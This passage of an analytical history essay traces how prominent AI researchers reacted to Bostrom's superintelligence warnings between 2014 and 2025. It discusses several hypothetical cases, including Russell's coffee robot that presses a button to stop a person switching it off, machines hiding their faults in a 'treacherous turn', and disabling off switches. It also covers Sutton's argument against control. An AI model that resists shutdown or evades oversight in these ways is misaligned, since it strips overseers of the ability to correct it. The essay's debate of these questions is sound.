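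Shanahan considered putting moral constraints directly into a machine's reward function, the quantity it tries to maximise. Any action that violates a constraint would get "an overwhelmingly negative value", according to a passage from his book quoted in Tech Human's *The Technological Singularity*, so the machine should never choose it unnecessarily. He added that this is surprisingly difficult to implement. One difficulty is that most real actions carry some probability of harm. Suppose a delivery robot loses a billion points for injuring someone and gains 10 for a delivery, and each trip has a one-in-a-million risk of injury. The expected value of a trip is 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the robot stays in the garage. If the penalty is small enough, the robot makes deliveries, but it will also risk injuring someone for a large enough reward. The penalty also covers only what the designers define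 as an injury, so Russell's first premise still applies.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, who led one of the most successful neural network groups of the time in Lugano, Switzerland, said in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that Russell's concerns "seem reasonable". In the same answer, which Alexander quotes, he suggested his theoretical Gödel machine as a partial solution. The machine rewrites its code only when it can prove that the change is good according to its initial utility function. This would keep its goal from drifting, but it would also preserve a badly specified goal. Schmidhuber warned that other people could build Gödel machines with different utility functions, and that these machines would then compete, with some functions better suited to survival than others.

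### Support for research without alarm

Legg's next public statement was much milder than his 2011 interview. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, an essay for the same Edge collection, DeepMind's three founders wrote that safety was something "we should all be thinking about very seriously" (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They thought human-level AI would take a generation of talented researchers to build, which would give the field time to deal with the many subtle questions of safety and ethics. They did not mention extinction. The essay is weak evidence that Legg had changed his mind, because Google had bought their company a year earlier and three executives writing together may say less than any of them believes.

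Demis Hassabis went a little further that September in a BBC interview, Ahmed's *Google's Demis Hassabis*. He called the concerns of Musk and Hawking valid and wanted people to debate them "decades before" any system was powerful enough to matter. He dismissed *The Terminator* as extremely unrealistic. He worried about "unintended things" that the designers might have missed, a concern close to Russell's about omitted variables. Hassabis thought it was much too early to regulate because nobody yet knew what to regulate. He said researchers first needed a decade or so of empirical work on how to build a machine's goals and what values it should have.

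In a later interview, Demis Hassabis placed himself "in the middle" between people who see no risk and those, like Geoffrey Hinton, who see a great deal, according to a listener's notes titled *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*. He also said he would not be surprised if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, came within the next ten years. When Hassabis joined Google, he obtained a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's AI for military purposes. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* reports that by 2025 the promise was gone and Google was selling that AI to armed forces.

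Bart Selman of Cornell, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel, was more specific about what to do. In slides from early 2015, he explained why AI researchers could not simply copy the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975. The biologists could limit much of the danger from their experiments through physical containment. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but restricting the face recognition and navigation technology in them would be much harder because many harmless products use it too. Selman preferred to add safeguards to the systems themselves, such as provable limits on their behaviour or separate AI modules that monitor them as they run.

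In February 2017, Selman told Conn (2017), in *Bart Selman Interview*, that he was "quite certain" the catastrophic risk was not zero and that the impact could be very high. He thought some AI researchers should work on it, though not all. Multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss can justify almost any effort, but Selman asked for only a modest one. He was also concerned about AI that is too stupid. People assume that a self-driving car knows what driving is and will eventually brake, but it may not have seen them. He expected this danger to fade as machines improved, whereas the danger Bostrom described grows with a machine's ability. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Bart Selman*, he also wants research to guard against potential existential risks, and he lists among his interests the safety and interpretability of deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural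 network learns by trial and error.

Horvitz is the hardest to classify. He proposed a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford early in 2014, before the book came out, and founded it that year. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) included the loss of control to superintelligences among its topics, but as a question: "Are such dystopic outcomes possible?" He thought research might show how to prevent them, or calm people by showing that they were infeasible. He also thought that delays in adopting useful AI in fields such as health care would probably remain a bigger problem than the dangers some people had raised.

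In January 2015, after winning an AAAI prize, Horvitz said of the loss of control, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." The BBC's headline was *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. But ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quotes him more fully, and there he immediately adds that people will be "very proactive" about how they field AI systems. His optimism therefore seems to depend partly on precautions. Bostrom's pessimism was also conditional. The two men disagreed about how likely people were to solve the control problem in time, and Horvitz gave no argument on that point in his short statement.

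### Sutton's case against control

Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, expected superintelligence more confidently than most of the others and wanted a different response. In *Creating Human-level AI*, his slides for FLI's January 2015 conference, he put the chance of human-level AI at 25 per cent by 2030 and 50 per cent by 2040, and the chance that it would never come at 10 per cent. He based this largely on the falling price of computing. In chess, Go, language and vision, researchers had expected human ideas to matter most, but large-scale search or learning had worked better each time. He extrapolated the progress of Go programs to project a computer world champion in 2025, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016.

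He said the machines would be "inevitably much more powerful" than people are now, but he rejected the control problem as Bostrom and Russell had posed it. He called it an attempt to make slavery work, and told the audience that many of them were engaged in it. He argued that slavery is adversarial, so "if we make super-intelligent slaves, then we will have super-intelligent adversaries". He wanted people to share power with AIs instead, and his first step was "Lose your sense of entitlement". He also said people should set up social, legal and political mechanisms to make this go well, and accept that they will matter less.

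Sutton defined a slave as someone who works for another against their will and would stop if not coerced. That fits a machine that wants one thing while its owners use locks and off-switches to get another, but not a machine that wants what people want, which is what value alignment is meant to produce. His objection is therefore stronger against confinement than against Russell's proposal. His own plan relied on laws and bargains, which hold among people partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, yet he expected the machines to be much stronger than people. His slides did not address why such machines would keep the bargain if their goals were indifferent to human welfare.

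Sutton (2016) wrote in *The Future of AI*, the abstract of a talk in Vancouver that February, that superintelligences were not imminent but "may well occur within our lifetimes". He described himself as undoubtedly biased by 38 years in the field. According to galtay, a blogger who heard his keynote at a 2025 reinforcement learning conference, Sutton said that superintelligent agents are coming, that they will be good for the world, and that the main obstacle is inadequate learning algorithms.

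### How far each researcher went

The table covers what these researchers said from 2014 to 2017. The entries for McAllester and Schmidhuber are based on quotations in Alexander's article, some of which are undated and may date from before 2014.

| Researcher | Superintelligence is possible | Badly specified goals make it dangerous | The danger is large | Work should start now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
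| Hibbard (2014–15) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Omohundro (2015) | Yes | Yes | Expects harm, gives no size | Wants careful design |
| Shanahan (2015) | Yes, perhaps this century | Yes | Consequences potentially huge | Yes, at least discussion |
| McAllester | Yes, date unknown | Not directly addressed | "Incredibly dangerous" | Prudent to consider it |
| Schmidhuber | Yes, within decades on current trends | Finds Russell's concerns reasonable | Not stated | Not stated |
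| Selman (2015–17) | Unwise to rule it out | Value alignment needs attention | Risk above zero, impact perhaps very high | Yes, for some researchers |
| Hassabis and Legg (2015) | Expect human-level AI after a generation of work | Hassabis worries about unintended effects | Not stated | Yes |
| Sutton (2015–16) | Yes, perhaps within our lifetimes | No, he blames coercion | Yes, if people try to enslave AIs | Yes, on ways to share power |
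| Horvitz (2014–15) | Left open | Left open | Does not expect a loss of control | Yes |

Few of them tied their views to Bostrom's book as explicitly as Hibbard did. The Future of Life Institute thanked Bostrom for an "excellent and seminal book" in its survey of research questions, on which Russell and Shanahan gave feedback. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, used one of Bostrom's examples in his Edge essay to disagree with him. He argued that a mind that thinks like a human but a thousand times faster still could not have solved the conflicts of the Middle East.

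### Two lists of names

In May 2015 Ramez Naam, who had managed AI researchers at Microsoft but was not one himself, wrote *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* for Marginal Revolution. He observed that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers either, and quoted four researchers: Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Michael Littman of Brown University, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of the Chinese search company Baidu. All four were sceptical, but none of the quotations deals with a machine that competently pursues a goal its makers got wrong. Etzioni denied that a smart computer would create its own goals, Littman denied that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people, and Ng denied that the field was on the path to sentience. LeCun's remark was mostly about the people asking, who he said were seldom computer scientists.

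Alexander replied with a list of his own. He was tired of hearing that "real experts" did not worry about AI, and thought Naam and several journalists had picked the same few sceptics. He included only full professors at good universities with many highly cited papers, or very well-respected scientists in industry. All had to work in AI or machine learning and to have said firmly, more than once, that they expected "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk" from superintelligent AI. Ten living researchers qualified, including Russell, and he added Turing and Good.

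Because of the "and/or", the list includes people who expected superintelligence but did not fear it. The roboticist Hans Moravec embraced the idea of machines as humanity's evolutionary heirs, and Sutton opposed the kind of control that others on the list were trying to achieve. The evidence for some of the others is thin or old. Shanahan's entry relies on his publisher's description of a book that had not yet come out. For Marcus Hutter, of the Australian National University, Alexander quoted a 2012 paper in which Hutter imagined a virtual society of competing agents and suggested that the value of an individual life might suddenly drop. The paper shows that Hutter had an academic interest in the subject before Bostrom's book, but not how he reacted to the book.

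The researchers named are not fully independent of one another either. According to his entry in the participants' list for the Puerto Rico conference, the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), Legg worked on theories of superintelligent machines with Hutter at the Dalle Molle Institute in Switzerland. Schmidhuber was a director there. Russell and Omohundro advised MIRI. Alexander thanked people at MIRI and FLI for their help with the article, and both organisations wanted the field to take the risk seriously.

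Still, the list does what Alexander mainly wanted, which was to refute the claim that no real AI researcher is worried. Russell alone would be enough for that. But the list cannot measure opinion across the field. Ten names out of thousands could be there whether nearly all the other researchers agree or disagree with them, and the same goes for Naam's four.

One reader objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, much as people who hope for life on Mars may be drawn to astrophysics. Alexander answered that critics could not dismiss the researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant, because then they could never trust anybody. Another reader pointed out that both groups might be unreliable, for different reasons. If so, it makes sense to examine the arguments and give less weight to who is making them.

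### Whether the two camps really disagreed

Alexander worried that rival lists would suggest a bigger disagreement than there was. He thought the sceptics kept making two points, that human-level AI is nowhere near and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He and the leaders of the AI risk movement accepted both. Bostrom expected human-level AI later than the average respondent to his survey of researchers did. According to Alexander, sceptics and believers agreed that a few bright people should do some preliminary work and that nobody should panic, but the believers put more emphasis on the work and the sceptics on not panicking.

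Alexander's best evidence came from two of the sceptics. LeCun had said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and far off, people still needed to "design precautionary measures". Horvitz had told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Alexander offered nothing similar from Etzioni, Littman or Ng, so he showed that the camps overlapped but not that they generally agreed.

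People who disagree about the size of the risk can also agree more easily when a proposal is cheap. A person who puts the risk at one in ten thousand and a person who puts it at one in five can both support a handful of researchers, but they would disagree about spending billions or delaying a valuable product. Selman wanted part of the field to study the problem, while Hibbard wrote that there was ultimately "no limit to the effort that ethical AI merits". Alexander acknowledged serious differences about how quickly to act. He traced them mainly to whether people can wait until the problem appears, or whether progress might then be too fast for them to respond. That rapid progress is Bostrom's intelligence explosion, the part of the book that even friendly reviewers doubted.

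The Edge essays offer a rough check on both lists, because nobody chose the contributors to prove a point about AI researchers. MIRI collected excerpts from the 32 essays by computer scientists and software engineers. The invitation had mentioned Bostrom and existential risk, but many of these essays were about other subjects, such as privacy, the law or the limits of deep learning. The clearest warnings about machines with the wrong goals came from Omohundro, Russell, Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. All four had ties to MIRI, three as advisers and one as a researcher.

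A few of the others accepted part of the argument. The roboticist Joshua Bongard thought that machines told to survive, reproduce and improve would probably leave people very little time to study them. Thomas Dietterich, then president of AAAI, could not rule out an intelligence explosion, but thought engineers could easily prevent one by limiting the resources a system gives to the machines it designs. Rodney Brooks and the AI pioneer Roger Schank dismissed the fear altogether.

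These excerpts suggest that firm endorsement was uncommon among computer professionals in early 2015, at least outside MIRI's circle. But they are also a selection. MIRI's extract from the DeepMind founders' essay includes their complaint about doomsday images in the media but omits their call to take safety very seriously. A reader who saw only the extract could easily have put Hassabis and Legg on Naam's list.

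## Why prominent researchers dismissed the warning

Between 2014 and 2017, the leading AI researchers Rodney Brooks, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Michael Jordan all publicly played down the idea of dangerous superintelligence. They mostly argued that such machines were too far away to worry about, that machines have no drives or will of their own, or that the subject distracted people from real problems and fed hype. Many of these remarks were responses to Musk, Hawking or an interviewer, and few dealt directly with Bostrom's book. Not all the sceptics objected to safety research. Korbonits (2015) pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that LeCun and Etzioni had signed FLI's open letter on the subject in January 2015.

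### Too far away to matter

Brooks made the fullest case that advanced AI was far off in his November 2014 essay on Robohub. He compared AI with flight, where people had built winged aircraft for over a century but researchers at MIT had only recently got one to land on a branch, as birds do all the time. Faster computers helped, but the researchers mainly had to work out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks expected intelligence to require many advances harder than that one, and wrote that with spectacular luck AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" in 30 years. He wanted to see a simulated worm's brain produce all the worm's behaviour before he would believe that anyone might simulate a human cortex within 50 years.

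Brooks also cited *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014), an interview with a Berkeley professor and leading machine learning researcher. Jordan said it would take decades or even hundreds of years to understand the deep principles of the brain. Asked about the singularity, a popular name for the point when machines surpass people and keep improving themselves, he said it entertained him like science fiction but gave him no ideas for algorithms.

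Jordan's remark about the brain is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. In the same interview he said that the brain pretty clearly doesn't use backpropagation, the method behind deep learning's success. If engineers can make that much progress without copying the brain, they may not need to understand it to make more.

In a comparison that people remembered, Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (interview in Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, February 2015). He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. As evidence of how far machine learning fell short of human learning, he said translation programs had been trained on nearly every text available in both English and Chinese, far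 more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people did. That September he told Harris (2015), in *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*, that almost all the economic value of AI came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, and that researchers had not found the right ideas for other kinds of learning.

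Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of MIRI, had already answered the general argument in December 2014, in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He repeated Bostrom's reason for starting safety work early, which did not depend on human-level AI arriving soon, and thought the work would probably take several decades. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, published the next month, argued that if human-level AI were 200 years away and a safe version 250 years away, the 200 years would be little comfort. Brundage's complaint about the press was partly that it missed this point.

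MIRI also found a contradiction in Brooks's essay. Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions about human-level AI to show that such forecasts are unreliable. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and a suspicious number of predictions placed the event 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, but still told everyone to relax. Sotala replied in a comment that, in that case, nobody should be confident that it is far away either.

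Sotala's objection matters because even a small chance that human-level AI will arrive early can justify preparation. Suppose someone gives a 90 per cent chance that it is more than a century away and a 10 per cent chance that it will arrive in about 30 years. If the safety work takes 40 years, waiting has up to a 10 per cent chance of being too late. Brooks would have needed to put the chance of an early arrival at almost zero to justify waiting, and his own evidence about forecasting did not support that estimate.

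These replies show that a distant problem can still be worth studying, but they don't fully answer Ng, whose better point was that nobody knew how to do useful work on it yet. Legg had said something similar in 2011. MIRI pointed to its own research guide and to cryptographers, who were designing codes to withstand quantum computers that did not yet exist. But the cryptographers knew what kind of attack to prepare for, because in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor had published an algorithm showing which codes a quantum computer could break. No one had a comparable description of a superintelligence. In 2015 a researcher could reasonably have agreed with MIRI that the problem was urgent and with Ng that most early work on it would be wasted.

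Ng's Mars comparison has a different weakness. Overpopulation builds up slowly, and colonists could deal with it when they noticed it, whereas Bostrom worried about a failure that nobody could correct afterwards. Russell later argued in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison was a plan to move the whole human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived. Russell's version fits better if the intelligence explosion is fast, and Ng's fits better if progress is gradual enough for people to see trouble coming.

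Ng's evidence became outdated sooner than his comparison did. The language models of the early 2020s learned mainly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, without labelled examples, which is close to the kind of learning he had said nobody had worked out. They still needed far more text than a person reads, so he was right that people learn differently, but he was wrong to think that machines had to learn as people do to handle language well.

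### No drives and no will

Brooks thought that a machine would need both an intention to do harm and an understanding of people to be malevolent, and that deep learning supplied neither. His example was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner sold by iRobot, which he co-founded. He thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot in use. When it detects dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise fades. But it does not know that people exist, and it treats a person in its way like any other obstacle.

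MIRI replied that Bostrom had never assumed malevolence, or even consciousness. Deep Blue beats people at chess without wanting to. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of unwanted trades in 45 minutes and cost the firm $440 million, also without malice. The Roomba illustrates MIRI's point better than Brooks's. It is safe around people because it is small and weak, and a powerful machine that could not tell a person from a chair would be dangerous without intending anything.

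The Knight Capital case doesn't fully support MIRI's argument, though. It shows that software can do great damage without ill will, but the damage lasted 45 minutes and the software did nothing to prolong it. Bostrom's argument also requires a machine that resists correction. Brooks therefore still had a fair point when he remarked that such a machine would have to understand people well enough to outwit them. But his point is about competence, so the question is again how far away that competence is.

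Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, thought intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time", as he told Piatetsky (2014) in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* in February 2014, before Bostrom's book appeared. But in a half-joking Facebook post two years later, which Muehlhauser (2016) quoted at length in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, he called an AI apocalypse extremely unlikely and at least a few decades off. He argued that a machine that took over the world would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", and that building it would require many stupid engineering mistakes at once, like building a car with a 1,000-horsepower engine, no brakes and no way to turn it off.

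Muehlhauser answered that he and Bostrom had been saying "a few decades" all along, and that they feared harmful side effects of a machine's goals, not malevolence. Both answers are correct, but they don't address LeCun's best point, which was about engineering. If a catastrophe needs five independent mistakes, each with a one in ten chance, the chance of all five is one in 100,000. That figure holds only if the mistakes are independent. According to the theory of instrumental convergence, a capable machine with a badly specified goal has a reason to disable the brakes and the off switch, so one mistake could cause the other four. LeCun could have replied that engineers would fit and test the brakes while the machine was still too weak to interfere, but nobody in the exchange raised this point.

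### Etzioni in 2014 and in 1994

Oren Etzioni made the argument about will most clearly in a December 2014 essay. He wrote that the popular dystopian vision of AI was wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy", assuming that a smart computer would create its own goals and have its own will. After SeekingEternity (2014) posted the essay to the forum LessWrong, in *Etzioni*, one reader replied that a machine could be dangerous even if people gave it its final goals, as long as it could work out the intermediate steps itself. A machine that couldn't do that, the reader added, would be too weak to worry about. Another reader agreed but thought Etzioni's critics still needed to give a rigorous argument connecting general intelligence with autonomy.

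In a 2019 Facebook debate with LeCun, Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off on the way, and a button that stops the person from doing so. If the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, the robot can expect a reward of 0.99 by leaving the button alone and 1 by pressing it. Its best policy is therefore to press the button, even though it has no instinct for survival and no dislike of people. But the result also depends on whether pressing the button carries a penalty. If it reduces the reward by 0.02, the robot can expect only 0.98 by pressing the button, so it leaves the person alone. LeCun replied that competent designers would include safeguards of this kind in the objective.

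The example also supports Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy. The coffee robot misbehaves because its model of the world includes the person, the off switch and a button it can reach, whereas AlphaGo's model includes none of these. In an October 2017 lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology, Etzioni called AlphaGo a savant that is intelligent in a narrow sense but not autonomous, and he was right that its skill at Go would not lead it to resist being turned off. Intelligence and autonomy are separate properties, but engineers can combine them, and customers who want a task done without supervision will pay them to do so.

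Etzioni himself had studied how to stop artificial agents from causing harm while obeying orders. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it has not backed up. It also describes a construction robot that fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Neither machine has a will of its own. Both do what they are told, and the harm comes from what the order left out. Russell described the same problem 20 years later.

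Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of rule. A "dont-disturb" rule names something the agent must never make worse, even if that means refusing an order. A "restore" rule tells the agent to clean up afterwards if it can, for example by compressing again any files it had to open, but a direct order overrides it. As the agent builds a plan, it checks each new action against the dont-disturb rules. Suppose one rule forbids the agent to delete a file without a copy on tape, and the agent considers deleting a research paper. It has four possible responses:

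- It can disregard the conflict if the harm already existed before it started. Here the file still exists, so this fails.
- If the action does harm only in certain conditions, it can prevent those conditions. Deletion always removes the file, so this fails too.
- It can take some further step that makes the action acceptable, such as copying the file to tape first.
- It can drop the action and look for another plan.

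The method works only if the agent knows everything relevant about the world, nothing else changes the world while it acts, and every action has a predictable result. The method also protects only what somebody has thought to list. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged most of these limits and described the paper as a call to arms, warning that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers could make them safe.

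Etzioni could consistently have thought that careless agents were an ordinary engineering problem and that extinction was a fantasy. But the 1994 paper undercuts the reason he gave in 2014, because it shows an obedient machine doing damage without a will of its own. The paper also bears on Ng's doubt about early work. Its questions lasted, and researchers returned to unwanted side effects in 2016, but its algorithm mostly fell out of use because deep learning later displaced that style of planning program.

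### Distraction and hype

Along with his Mars comparison, Ng told Splinter that he worried more about jobs, which machines might destroy much faster than industrialisation had. A year later he said much the same to Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. By March 2017 he was more critical, saying that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash job losses, a problem Silicon Valley needed to own up to (Lynch, 2017). Etzioni told a Seattle audience in 2016 that the image of evil AI distracted people from unemployment and autonomous weapons, GeekWire reported.

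If public concern is limited, attention to one danger may well reduce attention to another. But neither man offered evidence that this was happening, and it was not happening with money. Brundage noted that Musk had given $10 million for research on AI safety, including $1.5 million for a centre led by Bostrom. Lynch quoted an estimate that AI earned $8 billion worldwide in 2016, and Musk's gift is about an eighth of one per cent of that.

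Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect on public opinion much later, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The complaint now looks wrong about ordinary readers. It may still hold for newspapers or legislators, since a survey experiment can't show what they would do with limited space or time.

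The fear of hype came from the AI winters, which LeCun, in a 2015 interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, blamed on exaggerated claims. Jordan told Gomes that a "big-data winter" would arrive within two to five years, but it did not. A warning about superintelligence can easily sound like an advertisement for it, since the warning is about enormously powerful machines. Muehlhauser and Bostrom predicted neither an early arrival nor exponential progress, but they could not control how the press covered the subject. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) complained that the obsession with superintelligence was getting "bigger, and dumber". Researchers who had lived through a winter had good reason to dislike that kind of publicity, whatever they thought of the argument.

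Jordan expected one because, he said, data analysts were working like engineers who build thousands of bridges without any science, so that some stand and some fall. He said society could not just hope that such systems work. He wanted real guarantees, which he thought would take decades to develop. Russell wanted much the same guarantees for more powerful systems.

Some advocates of safety research questioned the skeptics' motives in return. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compared AI researchers to tobacco and oil companies because the researchers' careers and funding depend on AI. This conflict of interest is real, but researchers who raise money for AI safety also have one, and neither conflict settles who is right. Yampolskiy's list of about 30 objections is more useful than his account of motives, because it includes nearly every objection in this section. To the objection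 that superintelligence is far off, he still gives MIRI's answer that safety may take even longer to develop.

### The arguments of 2017

In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, then said in a live video that people who talked up doomsday scenarios were being pretty irresponsible, because AI would make cars safer and diagnose diseases. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Delaying such benefits would be a real drawback of slowing AI down, but Zuckerberg's point is not a reason to avoid studying how to make AI safe. Neither man was an AI researcher and the exchange had little technical content, but it was the only part of the debate that many newspaper readers saw.

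In a far more careful essay that September, Brooks (2017) listed seven mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. He had described one of them in 2015 in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. When a person labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park", others rightly assume that the person knows roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether people can eat one. The image-labelling programs of 2017 lacked this knowledge. He added that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course.

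Another of his mistakes was assuming that exponential growth continues. The storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because people already had room for all their music. This is a good argument against Kurzweil, but not against Bostrom.

Brooks's strongest objection to Bostrom was that superintelligence would not arrive in a world otherwise like today's. He wrote that there would be annoying machines, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, long before anyone built a murderous one, and that people would adjust along the way. If he is right, engineers will get many chances to learn, and Bostrom's "one chance" is too strong. But the earlier machines would give warning only if they showed their faults, and in Bostrom's "treacherous turn" they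 would hide them.

Brooks also thought that physical equipment would slow everything down. Factories still ran on controllers introduced in 1968, and one large manufacturer aimed for three software upgrades every 20 years. He called the paperclip factory "a nutty fantasy" because people would be worrying about the wiring for decades. This seems right about factories but applies less to systems that act through the internet, where Brooks himself noted that companies release new software almost hourly. He was most dismissive of Russell's hope for mathematical proofs of alignment, arguing that people had lived with horses for thousands of years without any theorems about them. But people managed horses by being much cleverer than them, an advantage they would not have over a superintelligence.

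Parts of the essay are now out of date. By 2023, widely available chatbots could explain and correct a page of code and answer questions like the ones about the Frisbee. Brooks warned that people infer too much from a machine's performance on one task. He was right about the systems he described, but he did not allow for how soon a single system might perform well on thousands of tasks.

François Chollet, a Google engineer who wrote the popular deep-learning library Keras, attacked a different part of Bostrom's case in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (November 2017). He argued that no intelligence is general, because every mind is adapted to a particular body and environment. He also thought circumstances limit what a clever individual can do. In his view, most people with exceptionally high IQs lead fairly ordinary lives, and most human problem-solving ability lies in books,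 tools and institutions rather than in single brains. He concluded that a machine with a superhuman brain would face similar limits.

His best argument was that self-improving systems already exist. Scientists build better instruments and computers, which help them do more science. The number of scientists and the money spent have grown exponentially, but in his judgement progress has been roughly linear, because each discovery is harder to make than the last. Bostrom's own formula allows for this. If optimization power and recalcitrance both double every 20 years, their ratio stays constant and intelligence grows at a steady rate instead of exploding.

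Yudkowsky replied in December that a mind does not have to be good at every conceivable problem, only at those that arise in the actual world. He also noted that chimpanzees have no science even though their brains are not very different from ours, which suggests that a modest improvement in the brain can matter enormously. Chollet's evidence from science comes from a period when the number of scientists grew but their brains stayed the same, so it doesn't show what would happen if the researchers themselves improved or could be copied in minutes. Bengio had suggested a different limit in January 2015, in a passage Brundage quoted. He thought AI research might hit a wall because problems grow exponentially more complex, and that this might also explain why whales and elephants, with bigger brains than ours, are not superintelligent.

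Like Hanson's objection, these limits would weaken Bostrom's argument about permanence more than his argument about goals.

### Hinton and Bengio change position

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who with LeCun did most to develop deep learning, later became the best-known converts to Bostrom's concern, though neither had been a simple sceptic before. In *The Doomsday Invention*, Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom (November 2015), Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070, but thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. He also said that although a baby can control its mother, because biology has wired her to respond, less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton therefore already accepted that a superintelligence would be hard to control, but he thought the problem lay in the distant future.

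Bengio's views were also milder than the coverage suggested. MIT Technology Review's *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (2016) introduced an interview with him by saying that people who worry about dangerous machines misunderstand the state of computer science. Yet when asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences of AI, Bengio said, "Absolutely." Readers noticed this when they discussed the interview in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress hype and risks*. One of them contrasted Bengio and LeCun, who approved of such thinking, with Ng, who thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead.

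Both men changed their minds in the spring of 2023, mainly about how soon machines might become smarter than people. Hinton, who left Google that May to speak freely, said he had thought this was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. Large language models had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain but stored far more knowledge than any one person. He therefore suspected that backpropagation was a better way of learning than the brain's. He was also struck that identical copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it at once, which people cannot do.

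Bengio said that ChatGPT had made him revise his estimate too, from decades or even centuries to between a few years and a couple of decades. He had known the arguments about risk for years, but he admitted that it had been psychologically hard to accept that his life's work might be dangerous. He also said he worried about his children and grandchild.

Their conversion weakens the argument from distance more than any reply made in 2015, because two of the people best placed to judge how far away human-level AI was decided that they had been badly wrong. It has less bearing on the other arguments, since neither man's main reason for changing his mind was a new discovery about machines' goals. LeCun had seen the same systems and did not change his mind. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" and a projection of human nature onto machines, as Digital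 Trends reported in *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*.

Hinton and Bengio have since proposed remedies that draw on the earlier debate. In 2025 Hinton suggested giving advanced AI something like maternal instincts, returning to the one exception he had allowed ten years before. That same year Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict but not pursue goals. This relies on the distinction between intelligence and autonomy that Etzioni had offered as a reason not to worry, though Bengio treats it as something engineers must work to preserve.

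### Where the sceptics went

LeCun changed his views least. In 2016 he said any danger was at least a few decades away, and the next year he told Castellanos (2017), in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*, that human-level machine intelligence was still decades away. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence helps achieve a goal but doesn't supply one, according to Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*. Their argument is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but they used it to reassure people. LeCun left Meta (formerly Facebook) at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds AI models of the physical world. He thinks language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and expects designers to keep later systems safe by building in objectives and guardrails that the systems cannot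 override.

Ng said in 2025 that artificial general intelligence had been overhyped and that people would long be able to do many things AI could not. He had also accused large technology companies of encouraging fears of extinction to win regulation that would hurt their smaller competitors, a harsher form of his old complaint about hype. Brooks, still focused on robots, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies were spending billions of dollars on humanoid robots that would not learn to use their hands from videos of people, because human dexterity depends on a sense of touch that videos do not record.

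## The objection that good goals are not hard to specify

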